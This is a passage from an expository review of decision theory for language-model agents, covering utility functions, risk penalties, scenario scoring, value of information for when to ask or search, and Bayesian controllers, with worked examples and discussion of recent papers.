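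The correct formula needs an extra term for the product of the two attributes. It is u = 2H + W + 2HW, where H is 1 for healthy, W is 1 for wealthy, and each is 0 otherwise. Panchal explains that a positive coefficient on the product means that the attributes are complements, which are worth more together. A negative coefficient means that they are substitutes. Two documents that state the same hotel limit are substitutes, since the second adds little once the agent has the first, but a plain sum would count both in full. A penalty for redundant steps, like the one in Liu and colleagues' controller, roughly corrects for this overcounting.

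Designers still have a good reason to prefer sums, which require far fewer judgements. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 possible outcomes, so a general utility function needs 1,022 separate judgements once the best and worst outcomes fix the scale, while a sum needs only ten weights. Bacchus and Grove propose a compromise called *conditional additive independence*, in which two groups of attributes become additively independent once a third group has a fixed value. The utility function is then f(X, Z) + g(Y, Z), where Z is the third group. The hotel assistant fits this pattern because the values of being right and being quick add up once the stakes are fixed, and the stakes set the weight on being right.

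Game programmers arrived at something similar by experiment. Berliner first used a single weighted sum of features to evaluate every backgammon position (*Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, 1977). Berliner later sorted positions into classes and gave each class its own evaluation function, which improved the program's play.

A sum can also be close enough when additive independence fails. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, which treats the additive formula as a special case of more general ones, discusses using such formulas as approximations when their assumptions don't hold. A simple bound shows how much this can cost. Suppose the score S of every action is within d of its expected utility. Let a be the action with the highest score and b the one with the highest expected utility. Then:

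$$EU(a) \ge S(a) - d \ge S(b) - d \ge EU(b) - 2d$$

The agent loses at most 2d on each choice. If the actions' scores are far apart, ignoring a small interaction between attributes won't change which action it picks. The bound is of little use in the example of the employee with the deadline, where the interaction is as large as the value of a right answer.

### Steps that lead to other steps

The derivations so far treat each choice as if it settled everything. An agent that acts many times also has to count what an action makes possible later, like the robot recharging its battery. If r is the reward for a step and V(s′) is the value of the new state s′, both in units of utility, then:

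$$EU(a \mid s) = E[\,r + V(s') \mid a, s\,]$$

A score that covers only r gives the right choice if the average of V(s′) is the same for every action, because that average then cancels when actions are compared. Otherwise the score has to include an estimate of V(s′), which should be based on what this agent will do next. If a controller always stops after five steps, it gains nothing extra from reaching a state from which a better agent could finish in seven.

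*From Assumptions to Actions* gives an example of this. Two simulated household agents have to find objects and carry them to a given place. One of them, Bob, hasn't found any yet. He can fetch a basket 210 steps away, which would let him carry more at once, or explore an unsearched part of the living room 140 steps away. Fetching the basket brings the goal no closer by itself, so all its value lies in V. If the whole 210 steps are a detour, the basket is worth fetching only if it saves more than 210 steps on later trips. If there is only an even chance that it will be useful, it has to save more than 420 steps when it is. The paper's planner sends Bob to explore. That is sensible if the objects may be few or close by, but the distances alone don't determine which action is better.

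A score can account for the future without explicit planning. The UMass slides describe a program for noughts and crosses that keeps a table of the estimated chance of winning from each position. It looks one move ahead and usually takes the move with the highest estimate. If the estimates are right for a given opponent, the program plays perfectly against that opponent, because the chance of winning already takes the rest of the game into account. A chess program that scores positions by counting pieces has to search ahead before it counts, because the count leaves out the rest of the game.

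TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the 1990s, used the same idea on a larger scale. Its reward was 1 for winning and 0 at all other times, so its expected total reward was its chance of winning. It learned to predict this chance by playing against itself. Its evaluation function, though complicated, therefore estimated expected utility for a player who only wants to win. According to UMass, the former world champion Bill Robertie judged that TD-Gammon played almost as well as the world's best human players.

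### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Some designers want an agent to avoid risk, so they score each action by its mean result minus a penalty for how widely its results vary. A natural penalty is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their mean.

Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 and a 90% chance of winning nothing. Its mean is 1. Its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so its standard deviation is 3 and its score is 1 − 3 = −2. Declining the ticket gives a certain result of 0, which scores 0, so the agent declines even though accepting could not leave it worse off.

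A bigger prize would make no difference. For a prize m with probability p, the mean is pm and the standard deviation is m√(p(1 − p)). The score is positive only if p is greater than √(p(1 − p)), which happens when p is above one half. The agent would refuse a 49% chance of a million. A smaller weight on the penalty moves the threshold without removing it. With a weight of k, the agent accepts a free ticket only if

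$$p > \frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

so a weight of 0.5 still leads it to refuse any free ticket with less than a 20% chance of winning.

Expected utility can represent caution through a *concave* utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Russell and Song give the example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing. Most people would sell it for less than its average payout of 5,000 dollars. The sure amount that a person would find as good as the ticket is the *certainty equivalent*, and the gap between that amount and the average payout is what the person would pay to avoid the risk. If utility is the square root of money, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is the utility of 2,500 dollars. The person would therefore give up 2,500 dollars of average payout for certainty.

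That is a very cautious person, who would still take the free ticket. Its expected utility is 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32, compared with 0 for declining, and its certainty equivalent is 0.1. The same goes for anyone who prefers 10 to 0, because

$$0.1\,U(10) + 0.9\,U(0) > U(0)$$

whenever U(10) is greater than U(0). A concave utility function makes the agent give less weight to high results. A penalty on spread treats an unusually good result as a drawback, since it increases the standard deviation as much as an equally unusual bad result.

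The two methods agree, for example, when results follow a bell curve and the utility of x is −e^(−cx), for a positive constant c. The certainty equivalent is then exactly the mean minus c/2 times the variance, which is why finance often uses scores of this kind. The variance penalty goes wrong when results are lopsided, and the results of an information search are usually lopsided in the same way as those of the free ticket. The search will probably find nothing, but it may find the document that settles the question, and it rarely makes the answer worse. This is why the hotel assistant skipped a useful search when its uncertainty term penalised doubt about what an action would produce.

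### Ranking one scenario at a time

An agent that estimates probability and gain separately can still go wrong if it combines them in the wrong order. For example, an agent is looking for the last loaf of bread, which is in the kitchen with probability 0.4, the office with probability 0.3 and the bedroom with probability 0.3. Going to the kitchen has a gain of 1 if the loaf is there. Going down the corridor to the office and the bedroom has a gain of 0.9 if the loaf is in either room, because the walk is a little longer. The example ignores any other drawbacks of these actions.

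| Action | Kitchen (0.4) | Office (0.3) | Bedroom (0.3) | Highest single product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | **0.40** | 0.40 |
| Go down the corridor | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | **0.54** |

An agent that scores each scenario-action pair by multiplying probability by gain, and picks the highest-scoring pair, goes to the kitchen. An agent that maximises expected utility adds up the scores of pairs that share an action, so it goes down the corridor. Picking the highest-scoring pair also makes the choice depend on how the agent divides up the scenarios. If it treats the office and the bedroom as one scenario, "the loaf is down the corridor", that scenario has probability 0.6 and going down the corridor scores 0.54, so the agent switches to the corridor even though it has learned nothing new.

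The planner in *From Assumptions to Actions* scores such pairs. It asks a language model to reason about what to do next, then arranges the uncertain assumptions in that reasoning into a tree that branches on whether each assumption is true or false. Each path through the tree is a scenario and ends in one action. The model rates each path, and the planner takes the action at the end of the path with the highest score. The prompt for building the tree tells the model to keep paths that end in the same action separate so that the planner can compute expected values, which suggests that the designers had a sum in mind, but the paper describes no step that adds up the scores of these paths.

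The formula counts an action's gain as zero when the scenario is false, as in the earlier example of the empty kitchen. If every action's gain really were zero in that case, each product would equal the action's full expected gain. This assumption is reasonable for checking a cupboard for a cupcake, which helps only if the cupcake is inside, but less reasonable for sending a message, which can help in several scenarios.

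Adding up the paths would fix the choice between the kitchen and the corridor. But each path ends in the best action for its scenario, so the tree would still leave out any action that is never the best. To maximise expected utility, the agent must consider every action in every scenario, including scenarios where another action is better.

The delivery robot in *One-Off Decisions* illustrates this, because it has to choose whether to wear pads before it knows whether it will fall. On the short route, arriving is worth 100 without pads and 95 with them, and falling with pads is worth 35. Suppose falling without pads is worth 0 and the chance of a fall is 20%. Wearing pads then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, compared with 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80 for going without. A tree in the style of the household planner would have one path for "I will fall", which ends in wearing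 pads, and one for "I won't fall", which ends in going without. The paths score 0.2 × 35 = 7 and 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the robot would leave the pads behind. Each action appears on only one path, so there are no scores to add together, and the tree omits the 0.8 × 95 = 76 that wearing pads contributes when the robot doesn't fall.

The planner's ratings also raise the earlier problem of scale. The planner prompts the language model for whole numbers from 1 to 5 and converts them to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one path has a likelihood of 1 and a gain of 5, and another has 2 for both, at equal cost. Dividing the ratings by 5 gives products of 0.20 and 0.16, while mapping 1 to 0 and 5 to 1 gives 0 and 0.06. Both conversions preserve the order of the ratings, but they lead to different choices of path. Four experts who rated the same paths differed from the model by an average of 0.91 points on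 likelihood and 1.10 on gain, which the paper calls strong agreement. If the experts' ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always answered 3 would be off by an average of 1.2.

The planner still did well in its tests. With GPT-4o mini, pairs of agents finished household tasks in an average of 42.76 steps, compared with 46.80 for the best rival system and 47.34 for the planner without its scoring step. The test had only ten tasks, but the planner also beat its rivals with two other language models and in a second simulated environment. So scoring with a rule that can depart from expected utility worked better than not scoring. None of the experiments compared picking the best path with adding up paths, so they don't show how much the departure hurt performance. The choice of weight also mattered, since halving the weight on cost raised the average to 58.7 steps, which is worse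 than leaving out the scoring step.

### Can others exploit an agent that departs from expected utility?

An agent loses a little on average each time it refuses a free ticket. A stronger claim, from a well-known argument, is that agents who don't maximise expected utility will accept trades that are certain to leave them worse off.

The penalty on spread can cause this. Suppose the agent already holds the ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10. The ticket scores −2, while a certain loss of 1 scores −1 because it has no spread, so the agent will pay 1 to get rid of the ticket. It ends up with −1, when keeping the ticket would have left it with 0 or 10.

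Other losing trades are harder to arrange against an agent that uses scores. Money pumps against circular preferences need an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Fixed scores rule this out, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The preferences can become circular only if the scores change as the agent acts, for example because a penalty depends on what it has already done.

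Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the general argument as a way to predict how future AI systems with roughly human-level abilities will behave. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave earlier versions. One premise is that any agent that violates an axiom of expected utility is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Another is that developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and competent systems don't fall for such trades. The conclusion is that advanced systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility. Bales adds the premise that knowing this would help people predict what the systems will do, but rejects every part of the argument.

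Bales objects to the starting point, arguing that nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for agents that violate continuity. The nearest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or any smaller number. This looks odd, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays. An agent that assigned infinite disvalue to some outcome would behave like this, and Bales sees no easy way for an adversary to profit from it. If a swindler offered it infinite value for 100 pounds, the agent would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether it could use the money better.

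Bales also doubts that competent systems will avoid exploitation altogether. Company boards operate under heavy competitive pressure, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. On a board of three, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because circular preferences do them little harm or because voting has other advantages.

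An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have something suitable to trade. Even then, there are usually simpler methods. People get cheated through lies, threats and superior knowledge, which also work on a perfect expected-utility maximiser. With a detailed description of the world, the calculation needed to satisfy the axioms is too large for any computer to complete, and effort spent on consistency could go into something else, such as a better understanding of finance.

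These objections are convincing against the claim that capable systems must satisfy the axioms exactly. But Bales accepts as plausible the weaker claim that pressure to be competent pushes systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in choices they face often and in which others could exploit them. An exploiter needs, among other things, to know the agent's preferences, and this is easier than usual when the score is hand-designed, because anyone who has read the formula knows them. The agent can also lose without being exploited. Free tickets come up in ordinary work whenever a quick search might settle a question, and an agent that turns them down loses out each time.

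The most important objection for hand-designed scores is that "maximising expected utility" rules out no behaviour. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may like bananas best at one o'clock, carrots best at two and apples best at three, in which case its preferences are consistent even though the swaps appear to violate transitivity. More generally, any agent maximises expected utility under a utility function that assigns a positive value to doing exactly what it does and zero to everything else.

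The same trick works for any action score. Let each outcome include a record of which action the agent took and in what state, and set the utility of every outcome that follows action a in state s to S(a, s). Then:

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a, s)\, U(o) = S(a, s) \sum_o P(o \mid a, s) = S(a, s)$$

Every hand-designed score is therefore an expected utility for a utility function that depends only on the action, not on its consequences. In the hotel example, that function would assign 0.70 to "the assistant searched", whether the employee got the right limit or paid for a non-refundable room.

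Bales concludes that the theory has implications for an agent's behaviour only if there are limits on which utility functions count. Those limits are hard to establish for future AI systems because they depend on what goals the systems will have. They are easier to establish for an assistant, because the utilities that count are those of the people it works for. If a wrong answer has a utility of −40 for the employee, an assistant that searches instead of asking gives up 2 units of expected utility, even though it chose its highest-scoring action.

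## How should an agent weigh asking, searching and stopping?

Asking who is paying or searching the travel records only helps the hotel assistant give the employee a better answer later. A hand-designed score usually accounts for this with a bonus or penalty for uncertainty, such as the term Liu and colleagues include to keep their controller from stopping too early. Under expected utility, information is worth only as much as it is likely to improve the later decision, with no separate term for uncertainty. An agent therefore has no reason to resolve a doubt that couldn't change its decision.

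### How to calculate what a question is worth

The *value of information* is the utility an agent can expect to gain by learning something before it decides. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book on statistical decisions. *Value of Information*, by Yijiang River Dong and colleagues, applies it to language-model agents that can question a user.

The agent starts with a *belief* b, which gives a probability b(θ) to each possible value of the thing it doesn't know, θ. For the hotel assistant, θ is who is paying. If the agent acts now, the most it can expect is

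$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

Next it considers a question q and each answer y that the user might give. The probability of hearing y depends on how likely that answer is in each case:

$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid q, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

Bayes' rule then gives the belief the agent would hold after hearing y:

$$b_y(\theta) = \frac{p(y \mid q, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{p(y \mid q)}$$

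The best action under this new belief may differ from the best action now, and its expected utility is V(b_y). The agent averages this over the possible answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost c of asking:

$$\text{Net value}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

This is the expected-utility rule with a different zero point, so it picks the same actions. In the hotel example, when a wrong answer is worth 0, searching has a net value of 8.0 − 7.0 = 1.0 and asking has a net value of 6.8 − 7.0 = −0.2. When a wrong answer is worth −40, the net values rise to 9 for searching and 11 for asking.

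### The same confidence with different stakes

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the company is paying. Asking the employee would settle the matter but reduce utility by 0.5. A wrong answer has a utility of 0.

| | Right answer worth 1 | Right answer worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of answering now | 0.7 | 7 |
| Expected utility after the reply, before the cost | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the question | 0.3 | 3 |
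| Net value | −0.2 | 2.5 |

The assistant should skip the question in the first case and ask it in the second. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold can't do both. With a threshold of 80%, it asks in both cases, and with a threshold of 60%, it asks in neither.

Such thresholds are common. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that answers directly when its confidence is above a threshold and uses tools otherwise. Its designers select the threshold on a small set of examples. The value of information shows where the threshold should be in the simplest case. If the agent's best answer is right with probability p, a right answer is worth R more than a wrong one, and the question settles the matter, then asking is better when (1 − p)R is greater than c, or

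$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{R}$$

With a cost of 0.5, the threshold should be 50% when R is 1 and 95% when R is 10. A tuned threshold can therefore work well for an agent that always faces the same stakes and cost, but someone has to retune it when either changes.

Most searches and questions leave some uncertainty, and an agent then can't choose its next step from its confidence alone, even if it knows the stakes and the effort each option takes. *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that an agent thinks are probably wrong. The agent hasn't checked the first at all, so a quick test may be the best next step. The second has just failed a public test, so further diagnosis may add little and the agent should probably rewrite it. A rule based on a confidence threshold can treat both programs the same way.

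Even if an agent knows exactly how likely it is to succeed now, it also needs to know how much another step would improve that chance. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must choose how many tools to take from a ranked list before it starts a task. Suppose the task succeeds only if the agent has every tool it needs, and the agent correctly estimates a 60% chance that it already has them all. If success is worth 1 and taking one more tool subtracts 0.1, the agent should take the tool when that tool has a 30% chance of completing the set, but not when the chance is 5%.

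Feng and colleagues also prove that ranking tools by usefulness alone can select the wrong ones when the tools' costs differ. For example, if the tools' values add together, an agent should take a tool that adds 0.3 at a cost of 0.2, but not one that adds 0.6 at a cost of 0.8. An agent that takes every tool above some level of usefulness can't take the first without the second. In a test on retail customer-service tasks, their method, which learns when to stop from the utility at stake, cut the number of information-reading tools given to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success rate.

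### Information that cannot change the decision

Suppose that instead of asking the employee, the assistant can look up an old booking record that lists the right payer 80% of the time. The assistant is still 70% sure at the start that the company is paying, and a right answer is still worth 10. The record will list the company with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it does, the assistant will be 90% sure that the company is paying. If the record lists the client, the assistant will be 63% sure that the client is paying and will change its answer. Looking up the record raises its chance of being right from 70% to 80%, so the record is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

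Now suppose the record is right only 65% of the time. If it names the client, the chance that the company is paying falls from 70% to 56%, so "the company" is still the better guess. The assistant would give the same answer whatever the record contained, so the record is worth nothing. Checking it would still reduce uncertainty slightly, by about 0.06 bits on average, so a score with a bonus for reducing uncertainty would reward the assistant for looking.

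Information can be worthless, but before costs it can't have a negative expected value for an agent that uses it correctly. Write EU(a | b) for the expected utility of action a under belief b. Then:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid q) \max_a EU(a \mid b_y) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, EU(a \mid b_y) = \max_a EU(a \mid b)$$

On the left, the agent chooses after hearing each answer. In the middle, it has to choose one action for all answers, so its expected utility can't be higher. The equality holds because the updated beliefs average out to the original belief. The result assumes that the question changes only what the agent knows. A question that annoys the employee or gives a hotel time to raise its price has other effects, which belong in the cost.

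### A language model that supplies the beliefs

The calculation needs probabilities for the user's possible goals and for the answers the user might give. Dong and colleagues get both from the language model. They prompt it for a probability distribution over the possibilities, such as the animals the user might be thinking of. For each candidate question, the model predicts the user's reply for each possibility, which gives the probability of each answer. They then add the question and an imagined answer to the conversation and prompt the model for a new distribution instead of calculating one with Bayes' rule.

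The researchers tested this method in four domains. In Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to diagnose one of 15 conditions for a reward of 10. It also recommended flights to users whose preferences it had to infer from five earlier choices, and shopped for products after the researchers removed details from the users' requests. They compared this agent with others that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to ask, or asked until their stated confidence passed a threshold.

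According to the paper, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. GPT-4.1's results on the two guessing games show where the advantage came from.

| Method | Utility at 0.01 per question | Utility at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Ask 10 questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
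| Ask 20 questions (10 for a diagnosis) | **14.40** | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | **9.07** |

The published accuracies and question counts reproduce these totals if each one covers ten animal games and one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but asking every allowed question did slightly better because the penalty was so small. At 0.05, asking every question did poorly. The method did well at both penalties without tuning, while no fixed number of questions did well at both. The count of 18 apparently includes small shortfalls, such as 14.14 against 14.40, as matches.

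In one pair of games, the value-of-information agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. In the animal game, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it stopped after eight questions at only 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to make the same guess. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent estimated the value of another question at 0.70 at that point, so it continued to the thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis.

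The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 at a penalty of 0.05 per question but lost by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. The agent therefore probably overestimated the value of the answers.

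When a model re-estimates its beliefs after each imagined answer, the new beliefs may not average out to the old one, and the difference can be mistaken for the value of asking. The alpaca game shows a sign of this. The paper lists a confidence of 5% and a value of 0.26 for the opening question. The prompt allows three replies, "yes", "no" and "maybe", so one question can at most triple the chance of a correct guess, from 5% to 15%. With consistent beliefs, the question could therefore be worth no more than 0.10. The confidence figure may come from a separate prompt, but then the agent has two conflicting estimates of the same chance.

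The method has no threshold to tune, but it needs the rewards of 1 and 10 and the cost per question, all on one scale. Dong and colleagues set these values themselves. The cost is the same for every question, however many the user has already answered. The questions have to be closed, such as yes-or-no or multiple choice, so that the agent can list the possible answers.

### Looking one question ahead

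The agent also values each question as if it would have to act right after the answer, so it can skip a question that is useful only together with another.

Suppose the hotel limit is 250 if a client is paying and has approved the trip, and 150 otherwise. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.5. A right answer adds 10 to utility, and each question subtracts 1. If the assistant answers "150" now, it will be right 75% of the time, for an expected utility of 7.5. Suppose it asks only whether a client is paying. If the answer is no, it knows the limit is 150. If the answer is yes, it has an even chance of being right. Before subtracting 1 for the question, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, the same as without asking, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of asking only about the approval.

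If the assistant can ask the second question after a "yes", it will ask 1.5 questions on average and always give the right answer. Its expected utility is then 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, but an agent that looks only one question ahead never asks the first question.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to consider every answer to every question that might follow each answer. A quicker check is to calculate the *value of perfect information*, which is how much expected utility the agent would gain if it learned everything relevant without having to ask. In this example it is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. No series of questions can be worth more than that, so if every question reduced utility by at least 3, the assistant could stop without simulating any answers. A high value of perfect information means only that this check can't rule out asking, which may still not be worthwhile.

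### Searching when delay reduces the reward

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, use a simpler version of the rule for an agent that can retrieve a document before answering. Retrieval multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the chance of a right answer is p_now without the document and p_after with it, the agent should retrieve when

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{after}} \ge p_{\text{now}}$$

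For example, if the document would raise the chance of a right answer to 60% and γ is 0.5, the agent should retrieve only if its current chance is 30% or lower.

With a discount, unlike a subtracted penalty, the stakes don't affect the choice, because multiplying the reward for a right answer by ten multiplies both sides of the inequality by ten. A discount makes sense when waiting makes the answer itself less valuable, as with a price that is about to change. It doesn't fit a question that takes a minute of the user's time whether the decision concerns ten dollars or ten thousand.

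The researchers give a language model the probabilities and let it reason through the comparison itself. They first tried this on a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The agent can check a box, which reduces the prize's value, or commit to one. A model with 8 billion parameters followed the optimal policy in 94% of cases with the probabilities in its prompt, compared with 23% without them. When it had the probabilities but its step-by-step reasoning was turned off, it followed the policy in only 20%.

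The gains were smaller on tasks where the researchers had to estimate the probabilities. On 1,000 factual questions, always retrieving gave an average reward of 0.213 and never retrieving gave 0.226. An agent that decided for itself whether to retrieve reached 0.283. Adding estimated probabilities, corrected for the model's badly overstated confidence, raised this to 0.293. In a task that required reading data files of unknown format, an agent trained by reinforcement learning always tested the format before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. Including estimated probabilities in training made the agent adapt to the penalty, but its reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268.

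A rule like this also works less well when its inputs fit a new setting poorly. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, an adapted version intervened at every decision point and did worse than the paper's own controller.

### Reducing uncertainty or improving the action

Many question-asking agents choose the question that is expected to reduce their uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, H(b), and the average reduction is the *expected information gain*:

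$$EIG(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, H(b_y)$$

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show that this is a special case of the value of information. Suppose the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. Its expected reward under belief b is then

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \log b(\theta) = -H(b)$$

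If asking carries no penalty and acting reveals nothing, the value of asking exceeds the value of acting now by exactly the expected information gain. An agent whose only job is to report accurate probabilities should therefore maximise that gain.

Most agents have a job other than reducing uncertainty, so the question that yields the most information may not be the most useful one. Suppose the employee is going to one of eight equally likely conferences in Lisbon, all with the same hotel limit. Asking which conference it is would yield three bits of information but could not improve the agent's answer. Asking who is paying would yield only 0.88 bits, but it would be worth 3 with 10 at stake.

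REVOIR, an agent built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also considers that a user may correct a wrong answer. If a correction reduces the hotel assistant's utility by 1 and asking reduces it by 0.5, then answering now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, compared with 9.5 for asking first. The assistant should answer and wait for any correction, unless the employee would make a non-refundable booking before correcting it.

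On a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR's main advantage over a version that maximised information gain was that it took less of the user's time. Both versions had the same kind of beliefs and costs. A language model played the user and another graded the answers from 0 to 1. With a small model and no corrections, REVOIR scored 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, while the other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR needed 3.6 questions and corrections in total to score 0.57, and the other version needed 6.9 to score 0.58.

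REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, it satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It too looks only one step ahead, and it was tested only with simulated users.

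### When people ask

When deciding whether to ask, people also seem to weigh their uncertainty against the drawbacks of the alternatives. In one experiment in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies for characters such as a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, guess which kind of drink the customer wants, or ask. Participants asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted, but only if the full list was long. If it was short, they tended to list everything.

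The value of perfect information explains this pattern. Suppose a short, suitable reply is worth 1. Let ε be the chance that the bartender's best guess is wrong and δ the value lost by reciting the full list. Guessing is then worth 1 − ε and listing everything 1 − δ, so knowing the customer's preference would gain the smaller of ε and δ. The researchers estimated ε at 0.49 when the preference was unclear and 0.17 when it was fairly clear, and δ at 0.32 for a long list and 0.11 for a short one. For a long list, perfect information is worth 0.32 when the preference is unclear and 0.17 when it is fairly clear. For a short list, it is worth 0.11 in both cases. This model fitted the participants' choices better than versions that left out either ε or δ.

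A second experiment covered physical requests, such as getting a pot from one of several cabinets. Uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, but going from two possible cabinets to three added nothing. When a mistake would be more serious, as with a request to break down a door, the rating rose by only about 4.5 points.

### Should controllers be Bayesian?

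Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the controllers of language-model agents should make decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning, though the language models themselves needn't be Bayesian. A controller for a coding agent, for example, could keep a probability that the current program will pass its tests. It would treat each report from a model or tool as noisy evidence, update the probability, and request another report only if the report's expected value exceeded that of the resources needed to get it. The researchers want this probability kept separate from the model's word-by-word probabilities, which can be low when the same answer can be phrased in many ways and high when the answer is wrong.

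A controller of this kind can become overconfident if it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts with a probability of 70% and receives two favourable reports, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 90% and then to 97%. If both come from the same model with the same blind spots, the second may add nothing. To correct for this, the paper raises the weight of evidence from each source to a power α, which is below 1 for a source that is unreliable or repeats others. With α = 0.5, the two reports count as one, and the probability rises only to 90%.

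Many developers rely on prompts and fixed workflows instead of Bayesian control. The paper accepts that these work well in short or low-stakes tasks where mistakes are easy to correct, and that there is little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities holds such systems back. It argues that the case for Bayesian control gets stronger as tasks get longer, stakes rise and agents use more tools, because errors accumulate and fixed rules become harder to design. This is plausible, but the paper has no experiments to support it.

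Other approaches to decisions under uncertainty need no explicit beliefs. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy by trial and error, and robust control prepares for the worst case. The researchers reply that explicit beliefs are most useful when an agent has to judge whether more information is worth the effort of getting it, or decide when to hand a problem to a person. This claim is about convenience as much as rationality. A trained policy can make the same choices without storing a probability, but it may need retraining if a designer changes the penalty for asking a question.

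*Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* tests the position on six language models and nine coding benchmarks, and its results support it only under certain conditions. Bayesian control helped most when the final verification took a lot of resources, most programs were initially wrong, and the less demanding checks were informative but imperfect. Simple rules were better when verification took few resources, when public tests predicted the result well, or when the programs were likely to be right from the start.

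A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a correct program has a utility of 100, and the agent thinks its program has a 50% chance of being correct. A quick test passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, and running it subtracts 2 from utility. If verification subtracts 50, verifying immediately has an expected utility of 0. Testing first and verifying only after a pass has an expected utility of about 19, because a pass raises the chance of correctness to about 90% and a fail lets the agent skip verification. If verification subtracts only 5, verifying immediately has an expected utility of 45. The agent would then verify whatever the result of the test, because even a program that failed would have a 5.3% chance of being correct, just enough to justify verification. Since the test can't change the agent's decision, a controller that always verifies without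 testing avoids losing 2.

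## How are the terms estimated, and how accurate are the estimates?

The coding agent in the last example had exact figures for how often its quick test passed correct and incorrect programs. Real agents have to estimate these figures, along with the chance of success, the cost of each step and the risk of a serious mistake. An agent with bad estimates can apply the expected-utility rule correctly and still make a bad choice.

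### Where the numbers come from

| Source | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost proxy | The type of step, or a count of tokens, seconds or turns | A charge for the step |
| Stated confidence | A prompt for the chance of success | A percentage in the model's reply |
| Token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token it wrote | An average, or a measure of spread |
| Probe | The model's internal activity while it writes | A probability from a small separate classifier |
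| Trained predictor | The conversation so far, sometimes with a possible action | A forecast learned from how earlier attempts ended |

Cost proxies are the simplest estimates. SURE-Act, the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, uses a standard value for each kind of step, as Liu and colleagues' controller does. A developer can compare these values with the time or tokens a step takes, but must judge which measure best represents the burden on the user. In one test, SURE-Act lowered its measured interaction cost by 0.068 but made conversations 0.133 turns longer on average. A user who minds only the number of turns would be slightly worse off.

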